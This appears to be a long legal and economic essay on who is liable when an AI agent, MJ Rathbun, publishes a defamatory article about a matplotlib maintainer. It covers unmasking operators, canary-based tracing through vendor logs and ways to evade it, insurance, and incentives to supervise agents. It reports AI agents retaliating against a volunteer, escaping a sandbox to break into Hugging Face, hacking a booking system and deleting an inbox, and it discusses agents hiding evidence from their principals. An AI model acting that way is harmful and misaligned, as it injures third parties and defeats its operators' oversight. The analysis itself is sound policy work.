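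### Court orders to unmask an account holder

An American claimant can sue "John Doe", a placeholder for the unknown defendant, and ask the court for a subpoena ordering someone else to hand over records. Shambaugh would start with GitHub, which hosted both the agent's account and the article. GitHub's terms of service require a human to create each account and provide a valid email address, and they hold that person solely responsible for what happens on it. GitHub's corporate terms also define a "machine account", which performs only automated tasks. The human who registers one accepts the terms on its behalf and "is responsible for its actions".

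GitHub's records might lead only to a valid email address from a free service, with no name attached, and some IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Shambaugh would then need to subpoena the email company and the internet provider, and an operator who had disguised the connection could still remain unidentified. Payments may be a better lead, because a company that charged for the agent's virtual machine or language models should have billing details.

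Courts also protect anonymous speakers. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required claimants to try to notify the speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each element of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the speaker's right to anonymity. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), but did not require public figures to prove knowing or reckless falsehood before the speaker is identified, because a claimant can hardly show what an unknown person was thinking.

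Shambaugh would need similar leniency in proving careless supervision, because the operator he is trying to identify has the message logs that could prove it. The operator's anonymous admission that they let the agent handle replies would help him. The operator also has a weaker claim to anonymity than an ordinary critic, because the right to speak anonymously protects people who have something to say, and this operator denies having ordered the article or read it before it was published.

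Colorado, where Shambaugh lives, allows only one year for libel claims, so under its law he would have to sue by 11 February 2027.

### Tracing an agent through a model vendor's logs

The company that supplies the language model may know more about an operator than GitHub does, but it does not know what the agent did elsewhere. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the victim and the platform see the harm but not the model account behind it. The model company has logs linked to an account but cannot tell which of the many sessions it runs caused the harm.

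A 2026 incident shows the difficulty of identifying an agent's operator. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but could not tell from the traffic that it came from OpenAI. The connection emerged only because OpenAI had separately noticed unusual activity in its test.

Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two halves. It relies on the fact that an agent sends much of what it reads to its language model. If the method had been in use while MJ Rathbun was active, it would have worked like this:

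1. An authorised investigator, such as GitHub's abuse team, posts a comment for the agent to read. The comment contains a random reference code, called a canary.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read the comment, then sends the code and a narrow time window to each participating model vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the text that its models received during that window.
4. A vendor that finds the code looks up the account behind the session. It can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the details to the investigator for legal proceedings.

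Random codes work very well if the operator is not trying to hide. In the tests, the search recovered every code planted in a conversation or a web server's response. Codes on web pages sometimes disappeared before reaching the model, because many agents strip or summarise pages first. When another language model summarised the page, the most durable codes still got through more than 60 percent of the time.

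An operator can defeat a code by having software reword everything the agent reads. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues plant a secret combination of ordinary features, such as an angry tone, a certain topic and a habit of speech. Each feature is common, but few sessions contain the same combination at the same moment. The vendor uses a program trained to recognise the features (a classifier) and reports sessions that contain enough of them.

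The table gives results for five planted features. A match required at least three of them in conversations, and at least four in web pages and hacking exercises. "Targeted rewriting" means the operator knows the full list of possible features and rewrites each one found.

| What the agent read | Found, no evasion | Found after general paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked material wrongly matched |
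|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a false-match rate of 1.5 percent would put about 150 unrelated conversations on the list if a vendor had 10,000 running during the window. Planting nine features and requiring six to match lowers the rate to 0.2 percent, or about 20 conversations, but the search then finds only 79 percent of the marked ones. Investigators can start from such a list, but it cannot prove who ran the agent.

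The detection rates may also be somewhat higher than they would be in real use. A language model generated the test conversations, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to analyze. However, rewriting messages to evade detection can also remove details that an agent needs to do its job well. In a test with nine planted features, targeted rewriting removed 28 percent of the names and 27 percent of the numbers from the messages.

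The largest gap is that the method cannot trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no vendor then has logs. Chocron and colleagues exclude these agents, reasoning that most operators, including malicious ones, want the stronger models that vendors host. That is a good argument about sophisticated hacking but a less reassuring one about defamation, since a modest model on a home computer can write a false blog post. Shambaugh likewise pointed out that safety filters do nothing about open models on people's own machines.

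MJ Rathbun's operator used outside providers, and rotating among them would have done little to protect against this method. A single comment logged by any provider could have revealed an account. The investigator would have had to act while the agent was running or search for text the agent had already read. Chocron and colleagues allow the second approach if a passage is long enough and unique within the time window. Shambaugh's comment closing the code request might qualify, although it was public and other people's AI tools may have read it too. Vendors also keep logs for only a limited time.

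Even a correct match identifies only an account, which someone may have opened with a false name or a stolen card. A private claimant could not start the search alone, because the proposal restricts requests to authorised bodies such as the police and platform abuse teams. That restriction is sensible, since otherwise anyone could plant text to find out who runs an agent that criticises them.

### Registered algorithmic corporations

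*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI agents would run. An A-corp could hold money, make contracts and be sued in its own name. A public registry would record its owners before any harm occurred.

Cryptographic signatures would link an agent's actions to its owner. The owner gives a managing agent a private key, a secret number used to produce digital signatures. The registry publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check those signatures but not to forge them. The managing agent can issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as making purchases of up to $100. Each action carries a signature, so investigators can follow the chain of permissions back to the A-corp and then to its owners, even if the agent that acted no longer exists.

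Under a full version of this scheme, GitHub would have had to check MJ Rathbun's credentials before dealing with it, and Shambaugh could have obtained the owner's name through legal process. No one could argue that the agent was on a frolic when it wrote the article, because every action under the A-corp's credentials would count as the A-corp's own.

Arbel and colleagues accept that voluntary registration would not be enough. A business can refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle has no such choice, and neither does a person defamed by an agent. They would therefore require registration, require businesses and platforms to check credentials, and punish violations of either requirement. They also describe a lighter version for high-risk fields such as finance and healthcare, but it might not cover a hobbyist's coding agent.

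The main objection is that owners could use an A-corp to limit what they pay. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which a company's owners can lose the money they put in but not their other assets. A hobbyist might put $500 into an A-corp and let it run an agent with a blog. If the agent caused $50,000 of damage, the victim could collect only $500 from the company.

Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability still leaves some liability and would encourage people to register. Courts can also "pierce the veil" and make owners pay personally if they gave the company too little money, mixed its assets with their own or used it to conceal fraud. If that proved insufficient, lawmakers could make A-corps' owners liable without limit.

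This is too optimistic about piercing the corporate veil. One case it cites is *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), in which a taxi hit a pedestrian in New York. The taxi belonged to one of ten companies that, according to the pedestrian, the same man controlled. Each company had two cabs and the minimum insurance. New York's highest court held that this was not enough to make the man personally liable.

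Arbel and colleagues have a better answer in the rule that a company does not shield people from their own wrongs. They say an owner who negligently created a harmful agent would remain personally liable even if the agent acted through an A-corp. An A-corp would therefore cap what an owner owed under a strict or vicarious rule, but it should leave a claim for negligent supervision largely intact. Its remaining benefit to Shambaugh would be that it identified the owner.

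### California's ban on blaming the AI

Once a claimant has found the operator, the operator may try to blame the agent. California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), or AB 316, bars this defense in lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly caused harm. Such a defendant may not assert "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the ..." According to the law firm Baker Botts, the rule took effect on 1 January 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Shambaugh.

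The law mostly confirms what courts were already likely to decide. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for legislators, found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument. It gave one example of a defendant trying, Air Canada, which made the argument about its chatbot. Supporters told the governor in a letter available from the University of San Diego (2025) that the bill only clarified what even its opponents thought the law should be.

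Those opponents, the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Such evidence can bear on what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much of the fault belongs to others. The Legislature responded with Senate amendments that expressly preserve arguments on all three issues.

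Under AB 316, Rathbun's operator could not defend a claim in California by arguing that the agent decided on its own to attack. But the operator could still cite the agent's unprompted behaviour as evidence that no reasonable person would have expected an agent for fixing bugs to write about a volunteer's character. The claimant must still prove every element of the claim, so AB 316 does not make careful operators liable.

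The agent had made a version of the forbidden argument in a GitHub comment that Shambaugh quotes. It claimed that a human subordinate can be corrected or dismissed, and asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". The operator could have taken away its accounts or switched it off, which is a good reason for other states to reject autonomy as a defence too.

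### Shares for the operator, the developers and the platform

Comparative fault divides responsibility for an injury among those who contributed to it, usually in percentages. Suppose a jury awards Shambaugh $100,000 and assigns 70 percent of the fault to the operator, 20 percent to the developer of the model and 10 percent to OpenClaw's developer. Under joint and several liability, he could collect the full amount from any of them, and whoever paid could seek contributions from the others. Under several liability, each would owe only its own share, so if the operator had no money, Shambaugh could not collect the operator's $70,000.

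States differ on which rule applies. In California, defendants who share the fault are jointly liable for economic losses, such as a lost job, but only severally liable for distress and injury to reputation, which make up an unusually large part of the loss from a false article. Colorado generally uses several liability, and lets a defendant reduce their share by blaming someone the claimant has not sued. An operator there could blame a model developer even if Shambaugh had decided that the developer was too expensive to sue.

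More parties can be involved than in this example. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists the model maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. It also reports a case from Australia in which a man asked his agent to get him into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The man may not have wanted the agent to hack anything, and the developer may have failed to stop its model from breaking into computers.

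Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI companies are often in the best position to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy their models. The law professor Ryan Calo thought that American courts were unlikely to hold AI developers strictly liable under current law if the courts saw the technology as socially useful. Without strict liability, a claimant would have to show that the developer was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring the model.

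The operator should probably bear the largest share of the loss from the matplotlib article, because the operator had the most control over the agent. The model developer's share would depend on whether a reasonable company would have trained the model to refuse to write the article, or at least not to invent details. OpenClaw's developer should owe little, because OpenClaw's default personality lines were fairly harmless on their own.

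Because the operator rotated models, someone would first have to find out which one wrote the article. A company whose model only fixed bugs that week did not contribute to the harm and should owe nothing. If one model researched Shambaugh's history and another wrote the accusation, both developers' models might have contributed, though looking up public code contributions is innocent in itself.

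The operator's logs may show which model wrote the article, but the victim cannot count on them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and nobody could tell whose shot had hit his eye. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. That rule would help Shambaugh only if every developer in the rotation had been careless, as both hunters were. A developer is not careless merely for offering a model that may have written the article.

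Terms of service such as GitHub's also make the operator responsible. Shambaugh is not a party to GitHub's contract with the operator, so he normally could not sue for its breach, but he could use it as evidence that the operator knew a human had to answer for the account. A developer's contract with a customer likewise cannot take away a stranger's right to sue. The contract can require the customer to reimburse the developer, but that promise is worth little if the customer has no money. GitHub has better protection under Section 230, which would usually keep it from bearing any share of the loss.

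### Operators who cannot pay

Winning a judgment does not guarantee payment. An operator may have few savings. Federal law generally prevents creditors from taking more than a quarter of someone's take-home pay, and many states protect part of the value of a home. A lawyer who works for a share of the damages may therefore turn down a strong case against a hobbyist who has little that a court could collect.

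Bankruptcy can cancel the debt. American bankruptcy law makes an exception for debts from "willful and malicious injury", but the Supreme Court held in *Kawaauhau v. Geiger* (1998) that the debtor must have intended the injury itself, so bankruptcy normally cancels a debt for negligence. Negligent supervision is the easiest claim for Shambaugh to prove, but a judgment on that claim would also be the easiest for the operator to escape.

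### What home and business insurance covers

Insurance can solve this problem if the operator has the right policy. Standard American home insurance covers liability for bodily injury and property damage, so it would probably not pay damages for a false article. Many insurers sell an extension for "personal injury", which in insurance means wrongs such as libel and invasion of privacy. Umbrella policies, which provide extra cover above the limits of home and car insurance, often include personal injury cover.

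These extensions usually exclude business activities and statements that the policyholder knew were false. Neither exclusion clearly applies to the matplotlib operator, who had no known business and denies having read the article beforehand, so Shambaugh might be able to collect if the operator had bought such an extension. If the logs showed that the operator knew the accusations were false, the debt would probably survive bankruptcy, but the insurer could refuse to pay it.

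Companies are better covered, or at least were until recently. The standard commercial liability policy covers libel under "personal and advertising injury". Media companies and some internet businesses cannot rely on this part and normally buy separate insurance. The policy also excludes harm from online forums the company hosts or controls and from statements it knew were false.

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) reports that general liability policies began to carry exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Verisk, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, wrote the exclusions, and each insurer decides whether to use them. One version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury that arise from generative AI. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury. A letting agency whose AI agent falsely accuses a tenant of fraud would lose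 its libel cover under either version, because a language model composed the accusation.

Insurers are also selling new policies for AI. Bauer describes programmes from 2025 and 2026 that cover a single organisation with eight-figure limits. Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance for agents alongside its own safety standard. These products are for businesses. A buyer would need to check that the policy covers defamation, since insurance against poor AI performance may cover only the customer's financial losses.

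Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary, identifies two obstacles to pricing this risk: agents leave little record of what they did and why, and they can behave differently in the same situation. Li mentions an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta, for reasons that were hard to reconstruct afterwards. Li considers it settled that the owner is responsible for an agent's actions and thinks only the price is uncertain. The law is less settled for defamation, so an insurer has to estimate both how often agents will defame people and how often their operators will lose the resulting lawsuits.

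### Compulsory insurance and no-fault liability

A legislature could require operators to insure their agents, as Weil, Pistillo and colleagues propose for certain uses of AI. But without a register like the one for cars, nobody would know which operators had ignored the rule. Hobbyists whose agents only sort their email would object to paying for harm by agents that publish articles. A fairer rule might apply only to agents that can post publicly or contact strangers, with GitHub or the model vendor checking for insurance before giving an agent access.

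A platform that accepts an insurance certificate should not assume that the operator is careful. Bauer models how far an insured promise to pay damages helps clients distinguish competent professional firms from careless ones. The range of jobs for which it helps is at most proportional to W + (1 + λ)qK, where W is the firm's own capital, K is the insurer's capacity, λ is the insurer's markup over expected losses, and q is the probability that an audit reveals how competent the firm is. If the insurer never audits, q is zero and only the firm's own capital counts, however large the policy is. A certificate from such an insurer would show that an AI agent's victim can collect damages, but not that anyone had examined how the operator supervises the agent.

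A 2026 forum post, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposes instead that anyone who deploys a model be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it, even if no human did. The rule would apply to private individuals who run open models at home, so it would reach hobbyists whom vendors cannot trace, if somebody could identify them.

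The post extends this to criminal liability, which drew most of the objections in the comments. One reader accepted that a dog's owner should pay for the victim's stitches, but thought it absurd to treat the owner as if they had bitten the victim. Another predicted that individuals would set up a company solely to hold the liability for their AI. The author conceded that the law should be more lenient towards individuals and compared AI to an employee rather than a dog. Readers replied that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single employee's misconduct.

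Restricting the proposal to civil claims would answer the first objection but not the one about shell companies. *Gertz* would probably still rule out no-fault liability for an article like the one about Shambaugh. Making more operators liable also wouldn't help the victim of an operator who has no money, so one reader suggested compulsory insurance for AI companies as well.

A victim who cannot find the operator would recover nothing under either rule. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. Model vendors and insurers could finance a similar fund for AI agents. Defamation claims would be harder to decide than car accident claims, because the fund would have to determine whether an accusation was false without hearing from the operator.

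## How each liability rule changes the reward for watching an agent

An operator gains little from supervising an agent if they expect few victims to find them and even fewer to collect any money. Economists treat liability as a price on causing harm and ask how a self-interested person would respond to it. They built their models for drivers, factories and employees, but the same reasoning applies to an operator deciding whether to read an agent's posts.

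### Care, activity and agents who cannot pay

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the economist Steven Shavell compares how well the two rules encourage people to reduce accidents. He separates the care people take each time they do something from their activity level, which is how much of it they do. Drivers take care by slowing down for corners, and their activity level is how many miles they drive. An operator takes care by reading posts before they go up, and sets the activity level by deciding how often the agent posts, or whether to run it at all.

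Suppose someone spends x on care, and the probability of an accident that would do L of damage is then p(x). The total expected cost is x + p(x)L, which is lowest when one more dollar of care would prevent exactly one dollar of expected damage. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both the care and the damage, so the cheapest level of care for them also minimizes the total cost. Under negligence, a person who takes proper care owes nothing, so proper care is usually their cheapest choice too.

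Even careful drivers sometimes hit people. Under a negligence rule they owe nothing for those accidents, so they have no financial reason to consider the risk when deciding whether to make a trip, and they drive too much. Strict liability makes them pay for every accident, which gives them a reason to drive less.

Liability is a weak deterrent when the person liable cannot pay. Sykes (1984), in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability*, points out that a business can profit from using agents who cannot pay, because victims bear part of the cost of its work. Vicarious liability removes that profit. Sykes had human agents in mind, most of whom own something. An AI agent owns nothing, so if the law held only the agent responsible, the operator would have no financial reason to take care.

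Sykes also thinks that much depends on how easily the principal can observe the agent. An employer who can easily see how someone drives can give orders and dismiss a driver who disobeys. An employer who can't must rely on bonuses and penalties tied to accidents, and penalties do little to deter people without money. An operator cannot fine an AI agent, but can arrange to read everything it writes before anyone else does. That makes operators better placed to control what their agents publish than many employers are to control their drivers.

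### An invented example

In this hypothetical example, an agent makes 1,000 posts a year. One of them, which nobody can identify in advance, is defamatory and does $50,000 of harm. Reading a post takes $5 worth of the operator's time, and a reader catches the defamatory one 80 percent of the time.

Review is worthwhile for the operator if it costs less than the amount by which it reduces expected damages, which are the damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay them.

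| Rule | Operator's expected cost without review | With review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every victim collects | $50,000 | $5,000 + $10,000 | Review |
| Strict liability, one victim in ten collects | $5,000 | $5,000 + $1,000 | No review |
| Negligence, every victim collects, review counts as proper care | $50,000 | $5,000 | Review |
| Liability only for posts a human has read | $0 | $5,000 + $10,000 | No review |

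Under full strict liability, review costs the operator $5,000 and saves it $40,000. *Gertz* bars American courts from applying that rule to an article like the one about Shambaugh, but the rule is a useful standard of comparison. If only one victim in ten can find and sue the operator, review saves the operator $4,000, and a self-interested operator drops it even though it would still prevent $40,000 of harm. With these numbers, review pays for itself only if more than one victim in eight collects.

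An operator's lack of money has a similar effect. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains that a person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since they cannot lose more than they have. He finds the problem less severe under negligence, because proper care then removes liability altogether instead of only making it less likely.

Suppose the operator in the example has only $6,000. Under strict liability, review reduces the expected payment from $6,000 to $1,200, which saves $4,800, but review costs $5,000. Under negligence, review saves the whole $6,000 and is worth doing. An operator with less than $5,000 would skip review under either rule.

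Courts could try to make up for the victims who never sue by awarding more to those who do. If one in ten collects, damages of $500,000 would restore the full incentive. But few hobbyists could pay that much, and *Gertz* would usually rule out an award above the proven injury. Compulsory insurance would help cover what hobbyists cannot pay, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that it weakens the incentive to take care if insurers cannot observe how careful their customers are.

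In the same example, the liability rule also affects whether the operator runs the agent at all. With review, the agent costs society $15,000 a year in reading time and remaining harm. Under strict liability, the operator pays all of this and will run the agent only if it is worth more than $15,000 to them. Under negligence, the operator pays only for the reading, so they will keep running an agent worth $8,000 to them even if nobody else benefits from it.

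### Rules that penalise looking

In the last row of the table, reading the posts makes the operator $15,000 worse off and society $35,000 better off. No court has adopted a rule that makes operators liable only for what a human has read, but several existing rules similarly reward ignorance.

If a legislature extended the actual-knowledge test in England's Animals Act to AI agents, an operator who never opened the logs would be safer from liability than one who read them and found insults. American libel law already has this effect when the victim is a public figure, because someone who has not read a post can hardly have serious doubts about its truth.

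The UK taskforce's publication test creates the same problem because, as Mishcon de Reya explains, manual review makes a person more likely to count as a publisher. A hobbyist might reasonably conclude that it is safer not to review what the agent writes. Comparing agents to contractors also favours hands-off operators, since control over the details of the work suggests employment.

Copyright law has a similar rule. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act protects online services from some claims over material their users upload, but *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that evidence of knowledge or control can defeat that protection. The article proposes a different defence for AI developers, based on a careful comparison of the risks and benefits of a system's design, so that a developer could gain by looking for problems.

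Some people would rather not watch their agents, even when they have no legal reason to avoid it. The behavioural scientists Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan, quoted in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025), observe that people who delegate unethical acts seldom order them explicitly. They state the result they want and ignore how the delegate gets it, which also lets them blame the delegate afterwards. The matplotlib operator's instruction, "you respond, dont ask me", may have been mere impatience, but it had much the same effect.

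The law can counter an operator's incentive to stay ignorant. A "reason to know" standard covers operators who saw alarming posts and drew no conclusion from them, but not those who avoided seeing any. A "should have known" standard works better because an operator gains nothing by avoiding information that a reasonable person would have looked for. Companies have even less to gain from ignorance. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a 1952 New Jersey decision under which a corporation has notice of whatever its own records contain, so a company could not defend itself by saying it hadn't read its agent's logs.

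Courts can also treat wilful blindness as knowledge, but usually only if the person already suspected something, and an operator who pays no attention may never have suspected anything. The UK test's other factor, deliberate deployment to publish in the course of business, applies whether or not anyone reads the posts, so a company that runs a publishing agent gains little by not reading them. That factor is less of a risk for hobbyists, but they too may lose the honest opinion defence if they leave posts unread.

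These measures don't have to succeed every time. Suppose that, in the invented example, an operator who reads a defamatory post and misses the problem is certain to pay. Review then costs $15,000 in total. Leaving the posts unread costs $50,000 multiplied by the chance that a court holds the operator liable anyway, so review is cheaper if that chance is above 30 percent.

### Why strict liability can discourage monitoring

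A strict rule can reward ignorance even though it applies regardless of what the operator knew. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, show that such a rule can discourage a company from monitoring its employees, because monitoring produces evidence that others can use against the company.

In their example, five employees of a firm that does not monitor commit a wrong, and each wrong has a one in five chance of detection. Monitoring deters two of the five but raises the chance of detection to one in two. If F is the penalty for each detected wrong and M is the cost of monitoring, the firm expects to pay:

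- 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring
- 3 × 1/2 × F + M = 1.5F + M with monitoring

Monitoring prevents two wrongs, but it leaves the firm worse off whatever the penalty F is, and raising F makes the difference bigger. As a real example of the danger to firms, Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, whose own documents and taped telephone calls gave the government evidence against it.

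Arlen and Kraakman distinguish measures that prevent wrongs from measures that help detect them. Strict liability works well for prevention because a firm usually knows better than a court which precautions suit its business. For detection, they prefer a legal duty to monitor, investigate and report. A firm that fulfils this duty escapes liability, so it loses nothing by finding a wrong. But it then has no reason to limit how much risky business it does.

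Their main remedy combines the two. A firm would face a high penalty if it failed to monitor, investigate or report, and a lower but still substantial one if it did all three. The lower penalty would equal the harm divided by the probability of detection, so on average the firm would still pay for the harm its business caused.

Reviewing an AI agent's output before publication mainly prevents wrongs, while logs and complaint channels help people detect them. The conflict Arlen and Kraakman describe is weaker for a public article, because the person it describes can often find it without the operator's logs. The conflict is stronger for harassment through several accounts, where the logs may be the only proof that one operator was behind them all.

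Their remedy also needs some adjustment for private lawsuits. Reducing damages for a careful company, unlike reducing a fine, leaves the victim with part of the loss. It would be better to compensate the victim in full whenever the operator is liable, and to add a separate fine for operators who kept no logs or ignored complaints. A legislature could base the fine on the missing records rather than on what the agent wrote, which should raise fewer First Amendment problems.

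Arlen and Kraakman also consider making a firm's monitoring records privileged, so that nobody could use them in court. They are sceptical, partly because the privilege would also protect guilty employees. It would be worse still for someone in Shambaugh's position, because the operator's message logs are the evidence he most needs.

### The operator's options

An operator has many options besides reading every post or none. The table compares the main ones under three kinds of liability rule, assuming that victims can find the operator and collect damages.

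| Option | Strict or vicarious liability | Negligence | Liability only with actual knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Worthwhile if it saves more than it costs | Strong evidence of care | Risky, because the reader learns what the post says |
| Narrower permissions | Worthwhile if the agent stays useful | Strong evidence of care | Safe but unrewarded |
| Checking by another AI | Worthwhile if cheap and fairly accurate | Some evidence of care | Unrewarded, and risky if it sends warnings |
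| Logs | Help to correct the agent, but also help claimants | Can prove care or carelessness | Risky to read |
| Complaint channel | Limits harm through faster removal | Valuable if someone answers | Risky, because complaints give knowledge |
| Shutdown | Worthwhile once expected damages exceed the agent's value | May be necessary after a serious warning | Worthwhile only after the operator learns of a problem |
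| Not running the agent | Worthwhile if the agent is worth less than its care and remaining harm | Worthwhile if it is worth less than its care | Seldom worthwhile |

Narrowing an agent's permissions is often the easiest precaution. A private page would have let the matplotlib operator follow the agent's work without exposing anyone else to the posts. The operator could also have let the agent submit code without letting it publish posts about the people who rejected that code.

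Reviewing only the riskiest posts can be worthwhile even when few victims sue. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts in the invented example mention a person, and the defamatory one is among them. If software holds only those 100 for review, the review costs $500 and still saves $4,000 when one victim in ten collects. A filter that looks for names would have caught the article about Shambaugh, though it would miss a victim who is described but not named.

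Holding a post for review need not stop the agent's other work. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends software that tracks which planned actions depend on the one awaiting approval and carries on with the rest. MJ Rathbun could have kept fixing bugs while its article waited. The same paper warns that checking afterwards may not be enough for irreversible actions, such as emailing a stranger. A blog post is easier to withdraw than an email, but people may have read or copied it by then.

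A second AI model could check every post cheaply. At ten cents a post, it would cost $100 a year. If it caught only half of the defamatory posts, it would save the operator $25,000 a year under full strict liability, or $2,500 if one victim in ten collected. It might miss the same problems as the first model, and it could not verify a claim about a private conversation. Under a rule based on knowledge, an operator would prefer a checker that blocked posts silently, because a warning would make them aware of the problem. Silent blocking would protect people from the blocked posts, but the operator would not learn of a fault in the agent's instructions.

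The reward for keeping logs depends on whether care is a defence. Under negligence, a log that shows an operator reading and correcting posts may be their best evidence. A complaint channel also produces evidence, because a prompt reply shows care and an ignored message shows carelessness. Courts could encourage such channels by treating operators as careless if they run a publishing agent without giving people a way to contact them.

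### Over-deterrence and token review

Strong liability can also make operators too cautious. Shavell notes that risk-averse people may take more care than is worthwhile under strict liability. A hobbyist who fears losing their savings might forbid an agent to mention anyone, or delete every post that attracts a complaint. This could suppress accurate criticism, but the operator has little reason to consider that loss because nobody sues over it.

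The operator also doesn't receive all the benefits of the agent's work. Suppose the invented agent is worth $8,000 a year to its operator and another $30,000 to scientists who use its bug reports. Under full strict liability, the operator would shut it down to avoid paying $15,000, although the agent does much more good than harm. Under a negligence rule, the operator would keep it running. Strict liability therefore works better for agents that mainly benefit their operators than for agents that do useful work for others.

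Negligence has the opposite weakness, because it can reward review done only for show. *Organizational Misconduct*, an article on American corporate liability, observes that courts and agencies typically ask whether an organisation had internal structures "ostensibly designed" to detect and discourage wrongdoing. An operator facing that test might approve every post without reading it.

Suppose clicking through takes 20 cents' worth of time per post and catches 5 percent of defamatory posts. If a court accepts the clicks as proper care, the operator spends $200 a year instead of $5,000 and owes nothing. Under full strict liability, the operator would have a good reason to read the posts, because clicking through would cost $47,700 in time and expected damages, compared with $15,000 for real review.

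The more agents do, the more tempted operators are to review their work only for show. Krook argues that human approval becomes impractical when networks of agents make hundreds of decisions in succession, and that companies want to avoid paying supervisors anyway. This is a serious objection to approving every action, but a weaker objection to having someone read the few posts that accuse a named person of something.

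Companies could also use a reviewer to take the blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites the legal scholar Fink's warning that a human overseer may become a "liability sponge", who absorbs responsibility for failures they could not realistically have prevented. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that if the law exposes to liability the supervisor who approves the last step, but not the designer of the faulty memory system that caused the error, the designer has little reason to fix the system.

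Courts can limit both problems by asking what the reviewer could do. *Acting with AI* would make a person's share of fault depend partly on whether the conditions allowed meaningful judgment. A reviewer with two seconds per post and no access to the agent's sources would bear less blame than one with ten minutes and the sources open. The company that set the two-second limit should bear more of the blame.

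### Requiring the agent itself to follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to shape the agent's behaviour more directly. They propose requiring AI agents, at least in some settings, to be law-following by design, so that they refuse to break the law even when it would help their principals. They fear the alternative, an "AI henchman" that obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal too much.

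Holding the principal liable would give a henchman a reason to avoid torts that are easy to detect and trace. For other torts, the henchman might prefer to hide the evidence, even from its own principal, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them. A rule that rewards operators for ignorance would make this concealment more valuable.

In an earlier blog post, *Law-Following AI 4* (2022), Cullen O'Keefe gives further reasons not to rely on vicarious liability. A human employee who commits a tort is usually liable along with the employer, but an AI agent has nothing of its own to lose. An agent can also estimate its principal's liability only if it can already judge whether an act is illegal. O'Keefe thinks it would be simpler to make the agent act on that judgment directly. The agent would then gain nothing by evading detection, because the act would be illegal whether or not anyone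 discovered it.

This argument is strong for capable agents that reliably behave as their developers intend. But O'Keefe and colleagues themselves say that current alignment techniques, which developers use to make models behave this way, frequently fail in leading models. While that remains true, somebody has to catch the mistakes, and liability gives the operator a reason to do so.

Defamation law is also hard for an agent to follow, because an agent trained never to defame anyone may still invent a detail that it cannot recognise as false. MJ Rathbun did not behave like a henchman either, since it published the attack under its usual account name and described its tactics on its own blog. In that case, a person who read the draft would have been more useful than an agent better at calculating its operator's legal risk.

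Operator liability could also make law-following agents more popular. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal constraints make an agent less useful to its principal, so some people will prefer an agent without them. If those people had to pay for the harm their agents caused, the unconstrained agent would lose much of its advantage. O'Keefe concedes in an earlier blog post that incentives for principals seem important, and the later article considers duties for both users and developers of agents. An operator who replaced a law-following model with an unrestricted one could then be liable for that choice, even if they never read the new model's output.

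## Evidence on how liability has changed supervision

The economic models assume that operators know what they could be liable for. The invented example also assumes that a person who reads an agent's posts catches 80 percent of the defamatory ones. Evidence from AI users and older liability rules suggests that both assumptions are often too optimistic.

### How people supervise agents now

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic examined how people used Claude Code, its programming agent, which then asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent.

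Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. This approach makes sense for code, which a user can test and correct before releasing it. It would protect someone like Shambaugh less, because an operator who steps in after an article is published cannot stop its first readers from seeing it.

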